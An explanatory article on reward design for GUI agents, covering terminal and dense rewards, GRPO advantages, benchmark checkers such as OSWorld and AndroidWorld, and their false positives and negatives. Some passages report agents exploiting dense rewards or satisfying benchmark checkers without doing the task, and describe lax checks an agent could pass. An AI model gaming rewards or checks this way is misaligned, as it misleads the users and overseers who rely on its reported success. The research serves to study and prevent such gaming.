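# Reward design for GUI agents: completion signals, dense shaping, and accuracy against generality

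## What is a GUI agent, and what is its reward made of?

A GUI agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical user interface. It looks at the screen and clicks, types and scrolls, much as a person would, until it has carried out an instruction such as "export this table as a CSV file". Developers build such agents because a lot of software has no API, a set of commands that other programs can use to control it directly. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists old finance and healthcare software, industrial control systems and many closed-source applications as examples. Success is harder to detect through a GUI than on the command line, where a program ends with an exit code, a number that marks success or failure. The screen shows no such number, so something has to interpret it to judge whether the agent succeeded.

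Most current GUI agents run on a multimodal language model, which takes in images as well as text. Developers usually train it first on recordings of people using software and then, in many cases, by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks, a reward function scores what it did, and training makes the higher-scoring behavior more likely. The agent therefore learns to do whatever scores well, which may not be what the user wanted.

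Designers commonly build the reward from two parts. The agent receives the terminal reward once, at the end of an attempt, if it completed the task. It can receive the dense reward at many earlier steps, for making progress. An agent trained on a terminal reward alone learns slowly, but an agent can exploit a dense reward by collecting it for progress without ever finishing the task. Both parts also involve a trade-off between accuracy (how closely the reward matches whether the agent met the user's goal) and generality (the range of tasks and applications the reward can score without new work for each one).

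### One attempt at a task

At each step the agent receives a record of the screen, most simply a screenshot. Many agents also get a structured description of the screen. This may be the accessibility tree, a structured list of buttons, fields and labels that the operating system maintains for screen readers, or, on the web, the DOM, the tree of elements from which the browser draws the page. These descriptions let the agent find a button without searching through pixels, but they depend on the application's developers having labeled things properly. Li and Huang (2025), in *A Summary on GUI Agents with Foundation Models Enhanced by Reinforcement Learning*, note that these descriptions often miss content in games and custom drawing areas. A screenshot includes anything a person could see on the screen.

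The agent responds with an action, such as clicking at coordinates (x, y), typing a string, scrolling or dragging. The screen changes as the software reacts, and the agent gets a new record of it. This repeats until the agent declares that it has finished or runs out of steps. The trajectory is the full record of what the agent saw and did.

A GUI agent might be asked to change the delivery address of order 1042 on an online shop's admin website, where staff manage orders, and save it. A competent attempt takes about 12 steps and passes four milestones, which are intermediate states or events that mark progress.

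| Steps | What the agent does | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Opens the order list, clicks the search box, types 1042, presses Enter, clicks the matching row | Order page open |
| 6–7 | Scrolls to the delivery address, clicks Edit | Edit form open |
| 8–10 | Clicks the address field, selects the old text, types the new address | Address typed |
| 11–12 | Scrolls to the Save button, clicks it | Address saved in the database |

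Anyone watching the screen could confirm the first three milestones, but not the fourth, because the database is not on the screen. A site usually shows a "saved" banner when it writes the change to the database, but a badly written site can show the banner and then fail to write the change.

Twelve steps is a moderate length for a GUI agent's task. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that the median task in OSWorld, a widely used test suite, needs six actions, and that about 12% need more than 20. Hu and colleagues describe trajectories of 50 to 200 steps. The figures differ partly because Epoch AI counts the fewest actions that would complete a task, and agents take unnecessary steps.

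### States, observations and returns

Hu and colleagues formalize all this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting step by step with incomplete information. It has eight parts:

M = (S, A, O, T, Z, R, γ, H)

S is the set of states. Each state describes the whole digital environment at one moment, including the displayed page, files, application memory and database rows. A is the set of actions, and O is the set of observations, such as screenshots. The transition function T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) gives the probability of each next state after an action, since pages can load late, pop-ups can appear and networks can drop. The observation model Z(oₜ | sₜ, aₜ₋₁) gives the probability of each observation given the current state and previous action. R is the reward, γ the discount factor, and H the horizon, or maximum number of steps.

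Li and Huang use a simpler model in which the screenshot itself is the state. This is convenient and probably harmless for many single-screen decisions, but it fails at the last step of the order-1042 task. Suppose the agent clicks Save and the page still shows the new address in the form. The screenshot can be identical whether or not the database holds the new address, so a reward computed from the screenshot alone would be the same in both cases.

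The agent chooses actions using its policy, π(aₜ | hₜ), which gives the probability of each action aₜ given the history hₜ of observations and actions so far. The agent needs the history because one screen rarely shows all the relevant information. When the agent scrolls down to the address, the order number may move off the screen, and then only the earlier steps show which order is open.

Training aims to raise the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards over an attempt with later ones discounted:

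J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and steps counted from zero, a reward of 1 contributes 0.99¹¹, about 0.90, to the return if it comes on the twelfth action, and about 0.55 if it comes on the sixtieth. A γ below 1 therefore favors quick completion, while γ = 1 makes timing irrelevant.

### Annotated screens or live software

Developers can train a policy on a fixed collection of screens or let it act in running software. With a fixed collection, people or other models have already recorded the right action for each screen, and the training program compares the agent's choice with that record, for example by checking whether a click lands inside the box around the correct button. No application runs, so there is nothing to load or break.

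Training on recordings is limited because they cover only the screens their makers visited. One wrong click can take the agent to a page it has no example for, where it is more likely to err again. Hu and colleagues cite a classic result on imitation: if the agent errs with probability ε at each step, the total loss over H steps can grow in the worst case as H²ε, so doubling the length of a task can quadruple the loss. Recordings also become outdated when interfaces change.

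In live training, the agent sees the consequences of its own mistakes and can learn to recover from them. But live training is slow. Hu and colleagues estimate that a single step takes 0.5 to 2 seconds, most of it spent waiting for networks and rendering. At that rate, one attempt at order 1042 takes 6 to 24 seconds, and a 200-step attempt can take nearly seven minutes. Training on a real shop is also risky, because a half-trained agent might send a customer's parcel to the wrong town. Developers therefore prefer copies that they can reset, and many train on recordings before moving to live training.

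The choice affects which rewards are possible. A recorded screen is enough to score a single click, but not to check whether a new sequence of clicks would have saved the address, because there is no running shop to process them.

### From reward to training update

A reward by itself is only a number. The training method turns it into an advantage, a measure of how much better an attempt went than expected, and the advantage sets the direction and size of the update. Many GUI agents now train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Hu and colleagues credit to Shao and colleagues (2024). It lets the current policy attempt the same task several times and compares the results:

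Âᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, μ the mean reward of the group, and σ the group's standard deviation.

Suppose the agent attempts the order-1042 task four times and succeeds once, for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. Training then makes the actions of the successful attempt more likely and those of the failures less likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model. If two of the four had succeeded, the advantages would have been +1 and −1, so a success is reinforced more strongly when it is rarer. If all four attempts score the same, every rᵢ − μ is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update.

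Older methods such as PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) train a second model, called a critic, to predict how much reward the agent will get. GRPO uses the group mean instead, which can save memory. In its simplest form, GRPO also gives every action in an attempt the same advantage, even pointless clicks made on the way to success.

### The two-part reward

Hu and colleagues write the ideal reward for a GUI agent as follows:

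R*(sₜ, aₜ) = 1[task completed at t] + λ · φ(sₜ, aₜ, g)

The star marks it as an ideal. The first term is an indicator, which equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Read literally, this term would reward the agent again at every step for which the address stayed correct, so in practice designers give the reward once, when the attempt ends, and it is called the terminal reward.

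The second term is the dense reward. The function φ (phi) takes the current state, the action and the goal, and returns a number for progress. Hu and colleagues do not define g or λ (lambda) beside the formula, but the usual reading is that g is the goal, here the user's instruction, and λ is a weight that sets how much progress counts relative to completion. φ needs the goal because whether an action counts as progress depends on the task. Clicking Edit helps if the user wants the address changed, but not if they only asked what the order cost.

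An invented example shows the terms at work. Let φ equal 0.25 whenever the agent reaches one of the four milestones for the first time, and 0 otherwise, and set λ to 0.4. Each milestone then pays 0.1. Now take four attempts:

- one completes the task and collects 1 + 0.4 = 1.4;
- one types the address but clicks Cancel, for 0.3;
- one stops at the order page, for 0.1;
- one never finds the order, for 0.

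GRPO needs one number per attempt, and these are the undiscounted sums over all steps. The advantages are about +1.70, −0.27, −0.63 and −0.80. With the terminal term alone, the three failures would have tied at −0.58. The dense term keeps the success on top and separates the near miss from the hopeless attempt. Adding such a term can change the agent's real goal, depending on how φ is built, and this φ is only one of many possibilities.

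Both terms take the state sₜ as input, but the state is partly hidden, so designers have to estimate both from evidence. If they run their own copy of the shop, a program can query the database and read what the agent never sees. On someone else's website they have only the trajectory, and a model has to infer from the last few screenshots whether the change went through. Even a database query checks only what its designer thought to check. If it checks only that order 1042 has the correct address, it will miss an error such as the agent overwriting the address on order 1041 while searching. Progress is even harder to estimate, because the database doesn't record how close the agent is to finishing.

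GUI tasks tend to leave more concrete evidence than essay writing does, such as a changed URL, a filled form or a new record. Hu and colleagues think this makes GUI tasks well suited to training on automatically verified outcomes, but they warn against assuming that such checks are complete or impossible to game. They sort existing rewards into hand-written rules, general models prompted to act as judges, and models trained to produce rewards. They describe the rules as the most precise and the prompted judges as covering the widest range of tasks, though the judges may base their verdicts on things that never happened.

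### The benchmarks, and where the frontier stands

Experiments on reward design mostly report results on a few shared test suites. *OSWorld* has 369 tasks on a real computer system, such as adding page numbers to a document, and most evaluations drop the eight that need Google Drive. AndroidWorld has 116 tasks in phone apps, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *AndroidWorld* page. WebArena has 812 tasks, some of them in content management, according to Steel.dev's *WebArena* page. They run on self-hosted copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting site, each with a controlled starting state.

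The best models have little room left for higher scores on the original OSWorld. On its corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, R&D World (2026) lists 85.4% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 85.0% for Claude Fable 5 as of June. The original paper reported a human baseline of 72%. Epoch AI judged that about a tenth of the tasks had serious errors, so the benchmark may not be able to measure much further improvement.

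Attention has moved to a harder successor, *OSWorld2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which has 108 long workflows. A skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours for each, and Epoch AI counts an average of 27 weighted checkpoints per task. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page gives that model 89.3% on version 2.1, against 81.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These scores include partial credit, so they can be much higher than the share of tasks an agent fully completes. On version 2.0, Vellum reports 77.9% for the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 when each satisfied checkpoint counts, as in a dense reward, and 41.7% when only fully completed tasks count, as in a terminal reward.

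The best scores on the other two suites are less clear. The top entry in LLM Reference's *AndroidWorld* table is 85.1%, which H Company reported in September 2026 for its Holo4-27B model, but scores above 90% had already been reported in late 2025 for agents that combine several models. For WebArena, Steel.dev lists a best score of 74.3%, from February 2026. Its top 20 entries include none of the newest frontier models, so that score probably understates what the best agents could do.

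Most research on rewards happens well below this level. Of the 14 open agents that Hu and colleagues compare, eight have 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In one typical result from their survey, a training method raised an agent's score on OSWorld from 15.6% to 20.4%. That result is better judged against the agent's earlier score than against 85%.

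## Why does a reward given only at the end slow learning?

An agent that gets only a terminal reward learns slowly for three reasons. It rarely completes a long task by chance, so most of its attempts earn nothing. When an attempt does earn the reward, that single number doesn't show which of the dozens of steps helped. And GRPO provides no learning signal when all the attempts in a group fail or all succeed.

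### Success is rare on long tasks

Suppose an agent takes the right action at each step with probability 0.9, independently of its other steps, and a single wrong action makes the attempt fail. It then completes a task of n steps with probability 0.9ⁿ. The table shows how quickly this probability falls as n grows, and how long the agent would have to run to get one success if each step takes 0.5 to 2 seconds, as Hu and colleagues estimate.

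| Steps in the task | Chance of success | Attempts per success | Running time per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 28% | 3.5 | 21 to 85 seconds |
| 25 | 7% | 14 | 3 to 12 minutes |
| 50 | 0.5% | 194 | 1.3 to 5.4 hours |

The 12-step row shows the order-1042 task. A task about four times as long needs over 200 times as much running time per success, because each attempt takes longer and far fewer attempts succeed.

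Actual training can be slower still. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on OSWorld's desktop tasks in *ARPO*. Eight attempts running in parallel took 3 minutes. If they kept to the 15-step limit used in testing, each step took at least 12 seconds, including the time the model needed to choose its actions. With 256 virtual machines running in parallel, a batch took 19 minutes, but a full pass through the training tasks fell from over six hours to about 1.2 hours. Parallel machines shorten training, but developers still pay for every failed attempt.

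The 0.9ⁿ model underestimates the chance of success in some cases because many mistakes are reversible. Lu and colleagues describe an agent that had to turn the 2 in "H2O" into a subscript. It clicked the superscript button, noticed the error on the next screen and pressed Ctrl+Z. Training raised its success rate on that task from 25% to 62.5%. The model can also overestimate the chance of success, because mistakes are not independent. An agent that has no idea where an application keeps a setting will get stuck there on every attempt, however good its other steps are, so more attempts may never produce a success.

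### One reward for many steps

Once a reward arrives, training has to work out which actions deserve it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Hu and colleagues write the training update as a sum over the steps of an attempt:

∇J(π) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) · Âₜ ]

The term ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make action aₜ more likely, and the advantage Âₜ scales that change. The simplest form of GRPO uses one advantage for the whole attempt, so a failure makes all of its actions less likely, including the right ones. In the 0.9ⁿ model, a failed 50-step attempt contains on average about 45 right actions and 5 wrong ones, and all 50 get the same negative advantage.

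Comparing attempts corrects some of this. When the four attempts at the order-1042 task are scored with the terminal reward alone, the success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has −0.58. The agent opened the order list in all four, so that action gets +1.73 once and −0.58 three times, which adds up to zero. It typed the address in the success and in the failure that ended with Cancel, so that action gets a total of +1.15. It clicked Save only in the success, so that action gets the full +1.73.

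If the agent also scrolled pointlessly up and down in the successful attempt, but in no other, the scrolling gets +1.73 too. Only further attempts can separate the scrolling from clicking Save, because the same scrolling will also turn up in failures. Long tasks need more of these comparisons because they involve more incidental actions, yet they produce fewer successes to compare with failures.

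### Groups in which every attempt scores the same

For a tied group, GRPO's advantage formula divides zero by zero. *TRCA* (2026), a training method for long tasks, sets the advantage to zero instead, since dividing by a tiny standard deviation would amplify numerical noise. The failed attempts may have failed at very different points, but the terminal reward gives no way to rank them.

If the agent succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts has mixed results is:

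1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

The two subtracted terms are the chances that all the attempts succeed and that all fail. For groups of eight, the formula gives about a 93% chance of mixed results on the 12-step task and 4% on the 50-step one. On the longer task, about 24 groups in 25 therefore use eight attempts each without producing an update from the reward. Enlarging the group raises the chance of mixed results no more than in proportion to the number of attempts. A group would need about 134 attempts to have an even chance of mixed results on the 50-step task.

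The formula is symmetric, so an agent that succeeds 99.5% of the time also gets mixed groups only about 4% of the time. This matters less because the agent has little left to learn about completing the task, although it may still be wasting steps. Mixed groups are most common when the agent succeeds half the time.

PPO has a milder version of this problem. *TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) studies long command-line tasks on which whole groups often fail. It points out that a critic trained on nearly constant rewards will predict them well, which leaves advantages close to zero everywhere.

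Developers often respond by discarding tied groups and drawing new tasks until the batch is full. This keeps useless groups out of the update, but *Selective Rollout* (2026) points out that the discarded attempts have already finished and used the compute. *Selective Rollout* instead tries to predict ties from the first part of each attempt and stop the tied groups early.

### How many training tasks produce a signal?

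In *SETA*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) built 4,567 command-line tasks, each with a set of automatic tests. With a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, only 49% of the tasks gave meaningful variation in reward, a finding the *TEV* paper cites. The share rose to 86% when they changed the reward to the fraction of tests passed, plus a bonus of 0.2 for passing them all.

Those extra 37 percentage points must come from tasks on which every attempt had failed, because attempts that all pass every test still receive equal rewards under the new scheme. Much of the missing signal was therefore in failed attempts that passed different numbers of tests. The new reward still comes only at the end, but unlike pass/fail, it gives partial credit.

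The 49% figure depends on the model being trained and the number of attempts per task, and it may not carry over from the command line to GUIs. The closest GUI measurement is lower. Lu and colleagues ran UI-Tars-1.5, an open GUI agent with 7 billion parameters, 16 times on each OSWorld task before training it. It succeeded at least once on 128 of the 369 tasks, or 35%. The share with mixed results can be no higher than that, since the agent may have solved some of the 128 every time. About two-thirds of the benchmark therefore gave an agent of this strength no signal in 16 attempts. Today's frontier models would leave far fewer of these tasks unsolved.

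Some tasks produce no successes because they are broken. Shen and colleagues had a model examine the logs of every task on which all attempts had failed, and it flagged 94 as badly designed. Typically, a test required a convention that was missing from the instructions. Running more attempts or using a more capable agent on such a task would only waste money.

### Replaying successes

Several methods leave the pass/fail reward as it is and change what the agent trains on. ARPO keeps a store of past successes for each task. When all eight attempts in a new group fail, it replaces one of them, chosen at random, with a stored success. The group then has one reward of 1 and seven of 0, so the success gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. Without the replacement, the group would produce no update. The store has a fixed size and drops its oldest entries so that the agent doesn't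 train on behavior too different from what it does now.

Lu and colleagues also trained only on the 128 tasks that UI-Tars-1.5 had solved at least once. The reward was 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, apart from a penalty for responses that the software couldn't parse as actions. Plain GRPO raised the agent's OSWorld score from 23.5% to 26.0%, and adding the store raised it to 29.9% (another comparison in the same paper gives 27.3%).

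These scores include the tasks the agent had trained on, so the team ran a second experiment with 32 tasks for training and the other 96 held out. On the training tasks, the untrained agent's success rate of 43.8% rose to 68.8% with GRPO and 81.3% with ARPO. On the held-out tasks, its success rate of 55.2% fell to 52.1% with GRPO and rose to 56.3% with ARPO, a gain of one task in 96. Replay helped the agent master tasks it could already do sometimes, but there is little sign that the skill spread to others. This may be due as much to the narrow training set as to the method.

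### Weighting tasks by difficulty

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MobileRL*, trained phone agents with three additions to GRPO.

The first is another form of replay, in which MobileRL stores the attempts with the highest advantages and mixes a limited number of them into later updates. A success has an advantage of +2.65 if it is the only one in a group of eight attempts, but +0.38 if seven of the eight succeed, so the store fills with successes on hard tasks.

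MobileRL also removes tasks that the agent repeatedly fails. If every attempt at a task fails for two epochs in a row (an epoch is one pass through the training tasks), the task enters a three-epoch cooldown. During the cooldown, MobileRL samples the task with a weight of e⁻ᶠ, where f is the number of consecutive failed epochs, so two failed epochs cut its weight to about 0.14. After the cooldown, MobileRL removes the task permanently.

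The third addition, the shortest-path adjustment, lowers the reward for slow successes:

R = r · (1 − α · (T − T_min) / T)

Here r is the pass/fail reward, T is the number of steps in the attempt, T_min is the number in the shortest success at the same task, and α is a strength between 0 and 1. With α = 1, successes of 12, 15 and 24 steps get 1, 0.8 and 0.5. A failure gets 0 regardless of length, so the agent gains nothing by giving up early. Xu and colleagues introduced the adjustment because, with equal rewards, long successes contribute more terms to the update and so bias training toward unnecessarily long attempts. Their published loss function divides by the length of each attempt, which should cancel that effect, so it is unclear how much of the problem remained.

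The adjustment also breaks ties between successes. Partly for this reason, *MobileGUI-RL* (2025) also used a reward that shrinks with length. Removing it lowered performance by 6.5 points for a model with 7 billion parameters and by 9.3 for one with 32 billion. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which magnifies small gaps. If seven attempts get 1 and the eighth gets 0.8 for taking 15 steps instead of 12, the eighth has an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had failed.

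Xu and colleagues tested the additions by leaving them out, with a 7-billion-parameter model on AndroidWorld:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 56.8% |
| All three additions | 71.1% |
| Without the shortest-path adjustment | 69.1% |
| Without removing hopeless tasks | 64.8% |
| Without replay | 63.6% |
| Without replay or the shortest-path adjustment | 58.5% |

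In the last row, where removing hopeless tasks was the only addition, training on the terminal reward added 1.7 points and became unstable after about 30 updates. Replay accounts for the largest share of the improvement. Each run was limited to 100 updates, which took over 40 hours. The version that kept the hopeless tasks was still improving at the end, so removing them may mainly save time.

Developers can also rewrite tasks that are too hard instead of dropping them. Shen and colleagues had a model simplify 505 tasks by removing steps or special cases. The median share of tests that their 8-billion-parameter agent passed rose from 6% to 38%. The agent then gets a signal it can learn from, but it is practicing an easier task than the original.

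### Are dense rewards unnecessary, then?

There is a case for skipping dense rewards altogether. A terminal reward is simpler, gives the agent fewer ways to hack the reward, and works when combined with replay, careful task selection and a capable starting model. MobileRL's best agent reached 80.2% on AndroidWorld without any reward for intermediate progress, and its gains were larger on the more complex tasks. *Endless Terminals* (2026) reports substantial gains from plain PPO with a pass/fail reward on 3,255 command-line tasks, filtered to ensure they were solvable.

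The starting model matters a great deal. MobileRL's 9-billion-parameter model began with a 7.7% success rate on AndroidWorld. Training on recordings of people using phones, and then on the same recordings with added reasoning, raised this to 66.2% before reinforcement learning started. If every task had the average success rate, the share of groups of eight attempts with both successes and failures would rise from 47% to 96%. Real tasks vary widely in difficulty, so the true figures are surely lower. Reinforcement learning then added 14 points, so most of the agent's final ability came from imitation.

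But a better starting model mostly postpones the problem. An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step completes a 50-step task 61% of the time, which is plenty for GRPO. At about 520 steps, its success rate falls to 0.5%, the same as that of a 90% agent on a 50-step task. Developers who want agents to do longer jobs will keep encountering tasks their models can rarely finish. The successes of *Endless Terminals* come from easy tasks. In the *TEV* paper's comparison, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash solved 83% of them on the first try and needed a median of half a minute.

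Replay and task selection help an agent learn from rare successes, but not from tasks it has never solved. ARPO left 241 OSWorld tasks out of training because the starting agent had never solved them, and MobileRL discards tasks for the same reason. Both methods also do little for credit assignment, since every step of a replayed success, including pointless scrolling, still gets the same advantage.

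The case for adding a dense reward is therefore weak when an agent already completes a task fairly often and attempts take little time and compute. It is much stronger when the agent never succeeds, although demonstrations and easier versions of the task are alternatives. Neither ARPO nor MobileRL compared its remedies with a dense reward on the same tasks. The *TEV* paper did make such a comparison, on 18 long command-line tasks. Its training discarded tied groups and drew new ones, yet a 9-billion-parameter model's average score stayed at 0.25 with a terminal reward alone, compared with 0.29 with a reward for progress. The difference and the test were both small, and a program could measure progress exactly on these tasks, which is seldom possible in GUI tasks.

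## How does a program check that a task is done?

Every training method described so far needs a way to tell completed tasks from failed ones. For many GUI agents, a program called a checker does this by inspecting what the agent left behind: database rows, files, the address of the open page, or an answer the agent typed.

Designers restore the software to a known state before each attempt. Otherwise, if an earlier attempt had already changed the address on order 1042, the next agent could pass the check by doing nothing.

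### Three real checks

*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) prints the code for a task in which the agent has to send a given text message to a given phone number. A set-up step empties the phone's message database, and another function picks a random phone number and message. When the agent finishes, the checker looks in the database for a message with the right number and text. A final step empties the database again. The checker reads the same storage that the app uses, so a redesign of the app's screens wouldn't break it. When an app's storage is hard to inspect, AndroidWorld reads the screen instead, for example to check the time displayed in a task that sets a timer.

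*OSWorld* uses two functions to check a task. A getter fetches the evidence and an evaluator tests it. If the task is to delete Amazon's cookies (small records that a website stores in the browser), the getter copies the cookie data out of the virtual machine, and the evaluator checks that Amazon's are gone. Some tasks need another step before the getter runs, such as saving an open file so that the getter can read it. Thirty of the 369 tasks are deliberately impossible, and the agent earns the reward for those by declaring that it can't do them.

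In one task from *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the agent must post a question on a forum about whether one needs a car in New York. The checker finds the newest post and tests whether its address contains "/f/nyc", the New York forum, and whether its text contains "a car in NYC". When a task calls for information, the checker compares the agent's answer with a stored one. It may require an exact match or only certain key words. If correct answers could take many forms, it uses a language model to judge whether the two answers mean the same thing, so WebArena's checking isn't purely programmatic.

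These checks cover only part of what the user wanted. A post announcing "I just bought a car in NYC" would pass the WebArena check. An agent that sent the message to the right person and then to every other contact would also pass the AndroidWorld check as printed.

### A check for order 1042

To catch side effects like that, a checker has to compare the whole database before and after the attempt. For order 1042, it might look like this:

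```
before the attempt:
    restore the shop's database from the saved copy
    before = read every table

after the attempt:
    after = read every table

    // Is the new address in the database?
    if standard_form(after.orders[1042].address) ≠ standard_form(NEW_ADDRESS):
        return 0

    // Did anything else change?
    for each change between before and after:
        if the change is not in ALLOWED:
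            return 0

    return 1

ALLOWED = order 1042's address, order 1042's "last modified" time,
          new lines in the staff log, login records
```

The function standard_form rewrites addresses in one style, so that "12 High St" and "12 High Street" count as the same.

The ALLOWED list is the hard part. Saving an order with a new address also updates a timestamp and adds a line to the shop's log. If the designer forgets the log, the checker rejects every correct attempt. If the designer allows any change to the orders table, the checker misses an agent that overwrote the address on order 1041. The checker also misses anything that happens outside the database, such as an email to the customer. *WorkRover* (2026), a system that generates training tasks, builds this kind of test automatically from a list of allowed edits and protected state.

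Designers can catch some checker mistakes before training starts. *UI-Mate* (2026) requires every checker to return 0 on the starting state and 1 on a reference end state. For order 1042, the checker would run once on the restored shop and again after someone has changed the address correctly. The first run would reveal that the order already had the new address, and the second would reveal the forgotten log. Neither run shows how the checker treats a different correct solution or an attempt that goes wrong halfway.

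### Correct work rejected, wrong work accepted

A checker's false negative rate is the share of successful attempts it rejects, and its false positive rate is the share of failed attempts it accepts. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors in OSWorld-Verified, using attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The checkers accepted 55.9% of its attempts at 361 tasks, or about 202. The team reviewed all the accepted attempts and found no false positives. Two annotators then reviewed the rejected attempts. One found 37 that had succeeded and the other found 35, with 34 in common.

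Counting only the 34, the checkers rejected about 14% of the successful attempts, and the agent's real success rate was about 65%. None of the 202 acceptances was a false positive, which is strong evidence, but not proof, that the checkers rarely accept failed attempts. Even if 1.5% of acceptances were wrong, a sample of that size would contain no false positives about one time in twenty.

Cui and colleagues describe three of the false negatives:

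- The agent had to switch Chrome's language to Korean. It did so with typed commands instead of the settings menu, and the checker had no provision for that route.
- The agent had to identify a photo of Mount Hua and rename the file after the mountain. It chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the checker's list of accepted names had only "Huashan Mountain.jpg", "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Hua.jpg".
- The agent had to add a column to a table that filled columns A and B. It used column D, and the checker looked only at column C.

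The third case arises partly because the instruction didn't specify where the column should go. Epoch AI found many such ambiguities when it reviewed OSWorld. In one task, the agent must align "the first textbox" on several slides, which could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. On some slides the box belongs to a group, so it's also unclear what counts as the first one. One of the two reviewers considered the task fatally ambiguous, while the other thought a sensible guess was possible and turned out to be right. In such cases the checker partly measures whether the agent guesses what the task's author meant.

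The tenth of OSWorld tasks that Epoch AI judged seriously faulty have more varied problems. One task's stored answer is wrong. A car-rental task gives only dates, but its checker also requires pick-up and return at noon. In another task, the agent must zoom out a little because a spreadsheet's cells are too big. The checker tests only that the zoom level has dropped from 260%, so an agent that zoomed out to an unreadable 10% would pass. Such a lax check is compatible with the audit by Cui and colleagues, because the agents in a particular sample may not benefit from it.

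*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, either because the checker rejected a success or because the task was broken.

| Benchmark | What the checker reads | Failures reviewed | Successes rejected | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the virtual machine and applications | 57 | 8 | 2 |
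| WebArena | Answer, address and page content | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | Answer, address, page content and images | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | Records in business software | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | Answer to a question about the live web | 23 | 0 | 5 |

WorkArena's checkers, which read database records, made no detectable mistakes. WebArena's checkers, which often match text, had the highest error rate. Of the 23 failures they reported, 5 were really successes. The sample has only 23 or 24 attempts from each benchmark except OSWorld, too few for a firm ranking. It also includes only attempts that the checkers rejected, so it can't measure false positives. The web attempts came from AgentRewardBench. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) reports that AgentRewardBench itself found that rule-based checks can underreport success.

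In training, a false negative can teach the agent to avoid a method that works. Suppose two of four attempts at the order-1042 task succeed by different routes, but the checker accepts only one. GRPO then gives the accepted attempt an advantage of +1.73 and the rejected success −0.58, the same as the two real failures. If every attempt uses the rejected route, they all score 0 and the agent learns nothing from the task. False positives are worse in one respect, because they reinforce behavior that the user didn't want.

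Benchmark developers have corrected many checkers. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes one example, WebArena-Verified, which has audited tasks and reference answers and uses only deterministic checks. Deliberate abuse is a separate problem. Wang, Li and colleagues found in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) that agents could satisfy many benchmark checkers without doing the task, though auditors have since repaired many of the flaws.

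### Why checkers cover few tasks

A program that checks an order can't check whether an agent has cropped a photo correctly. OSWorld needed 134 evaluation functions for its 369 tasks, plus settings for each task. Designers can reuse some code. For example, AndroidWorld uses the same code to check whether a file exists for tasks in file managers, note-taking apps and media players. It also produces millions of task variations by filling 116 templates with random names, dates and numbers, but a new kind of task still needs new code.

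*OSWorld* reports that nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours on the benchmark, or nearly five hours per task. Preparing the starting state took about one hour, and writing and testing the check took about two. The rest went mainly to finding tasks and double-checking them. Five hours per task is practical for a test suite of a few hundred tasks, but training can use many thousands. *UltraCUA* (2025), for example, produced more than 17,000. Writing those by hand at OSWorld's rate would take about 83,000 hours, or roughly 40 years of full-time work for one person. The checks also need maintenance. Epoch AI notes that OSWorld's developers changed about 10% of the instructions after the major revision of July 2025.

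Once written, a checker takes little compute to run and gives the same verdict every time. *TimeWarp* (2026), a web benchmark, cites both as reasons to use checkers for training with GRPO. Its checkers agreed with a model judge on 99.87% of the attempts compared, but they only match text, numbers and lists in the agent's answers, which is easier than inspecting an application. For tasks with subjective answers, TimeWarp uses the judge.

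Checkers also need access to the software's internal state. Rawles and colleagues chose apps that store their data on the phone and require no login, which excludes a large share of the apps people use. *OSWorld* relies mainly on open-source applications, and its developers sometimes had to reverse-engineer a program to read its data, such as the encrypted account details in the email program Thunderbird.

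Only the owner of a live website can query its database. A checker can still read the page, but the page may change. Epoch AI found that about 10% of OSWorld tasks depend on live web data. The checker for one of them looks for hotel results at exact positions in TripAdvisor's page structure, so a redesign would make the task impossible to pass. Live sites can also block the agent. In their audit, Dong and colleagues found five AssistantBench tasks that were broken, all because of changes in the web environment, such as CAPTCHAs and search engines that had stopped working. Zhou and colleagues hosted their own websites for WebArena to avoid these problems.

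Developers can also have models build working copies of real websites, as in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026). A checker can read a copy's internal state, but an agent trained on the copy still has to cope with the ways the original differs.

### Having models write the checkers

In 2024, Rawles and colleagues had a language model draft specifications for question-answering tasks in a fixed format, including how to compute the right answer. The drafts often left out fields or included ones that didn't exist, so people had to review each specification, but editing a draft could still be faster than writing one from scratch.

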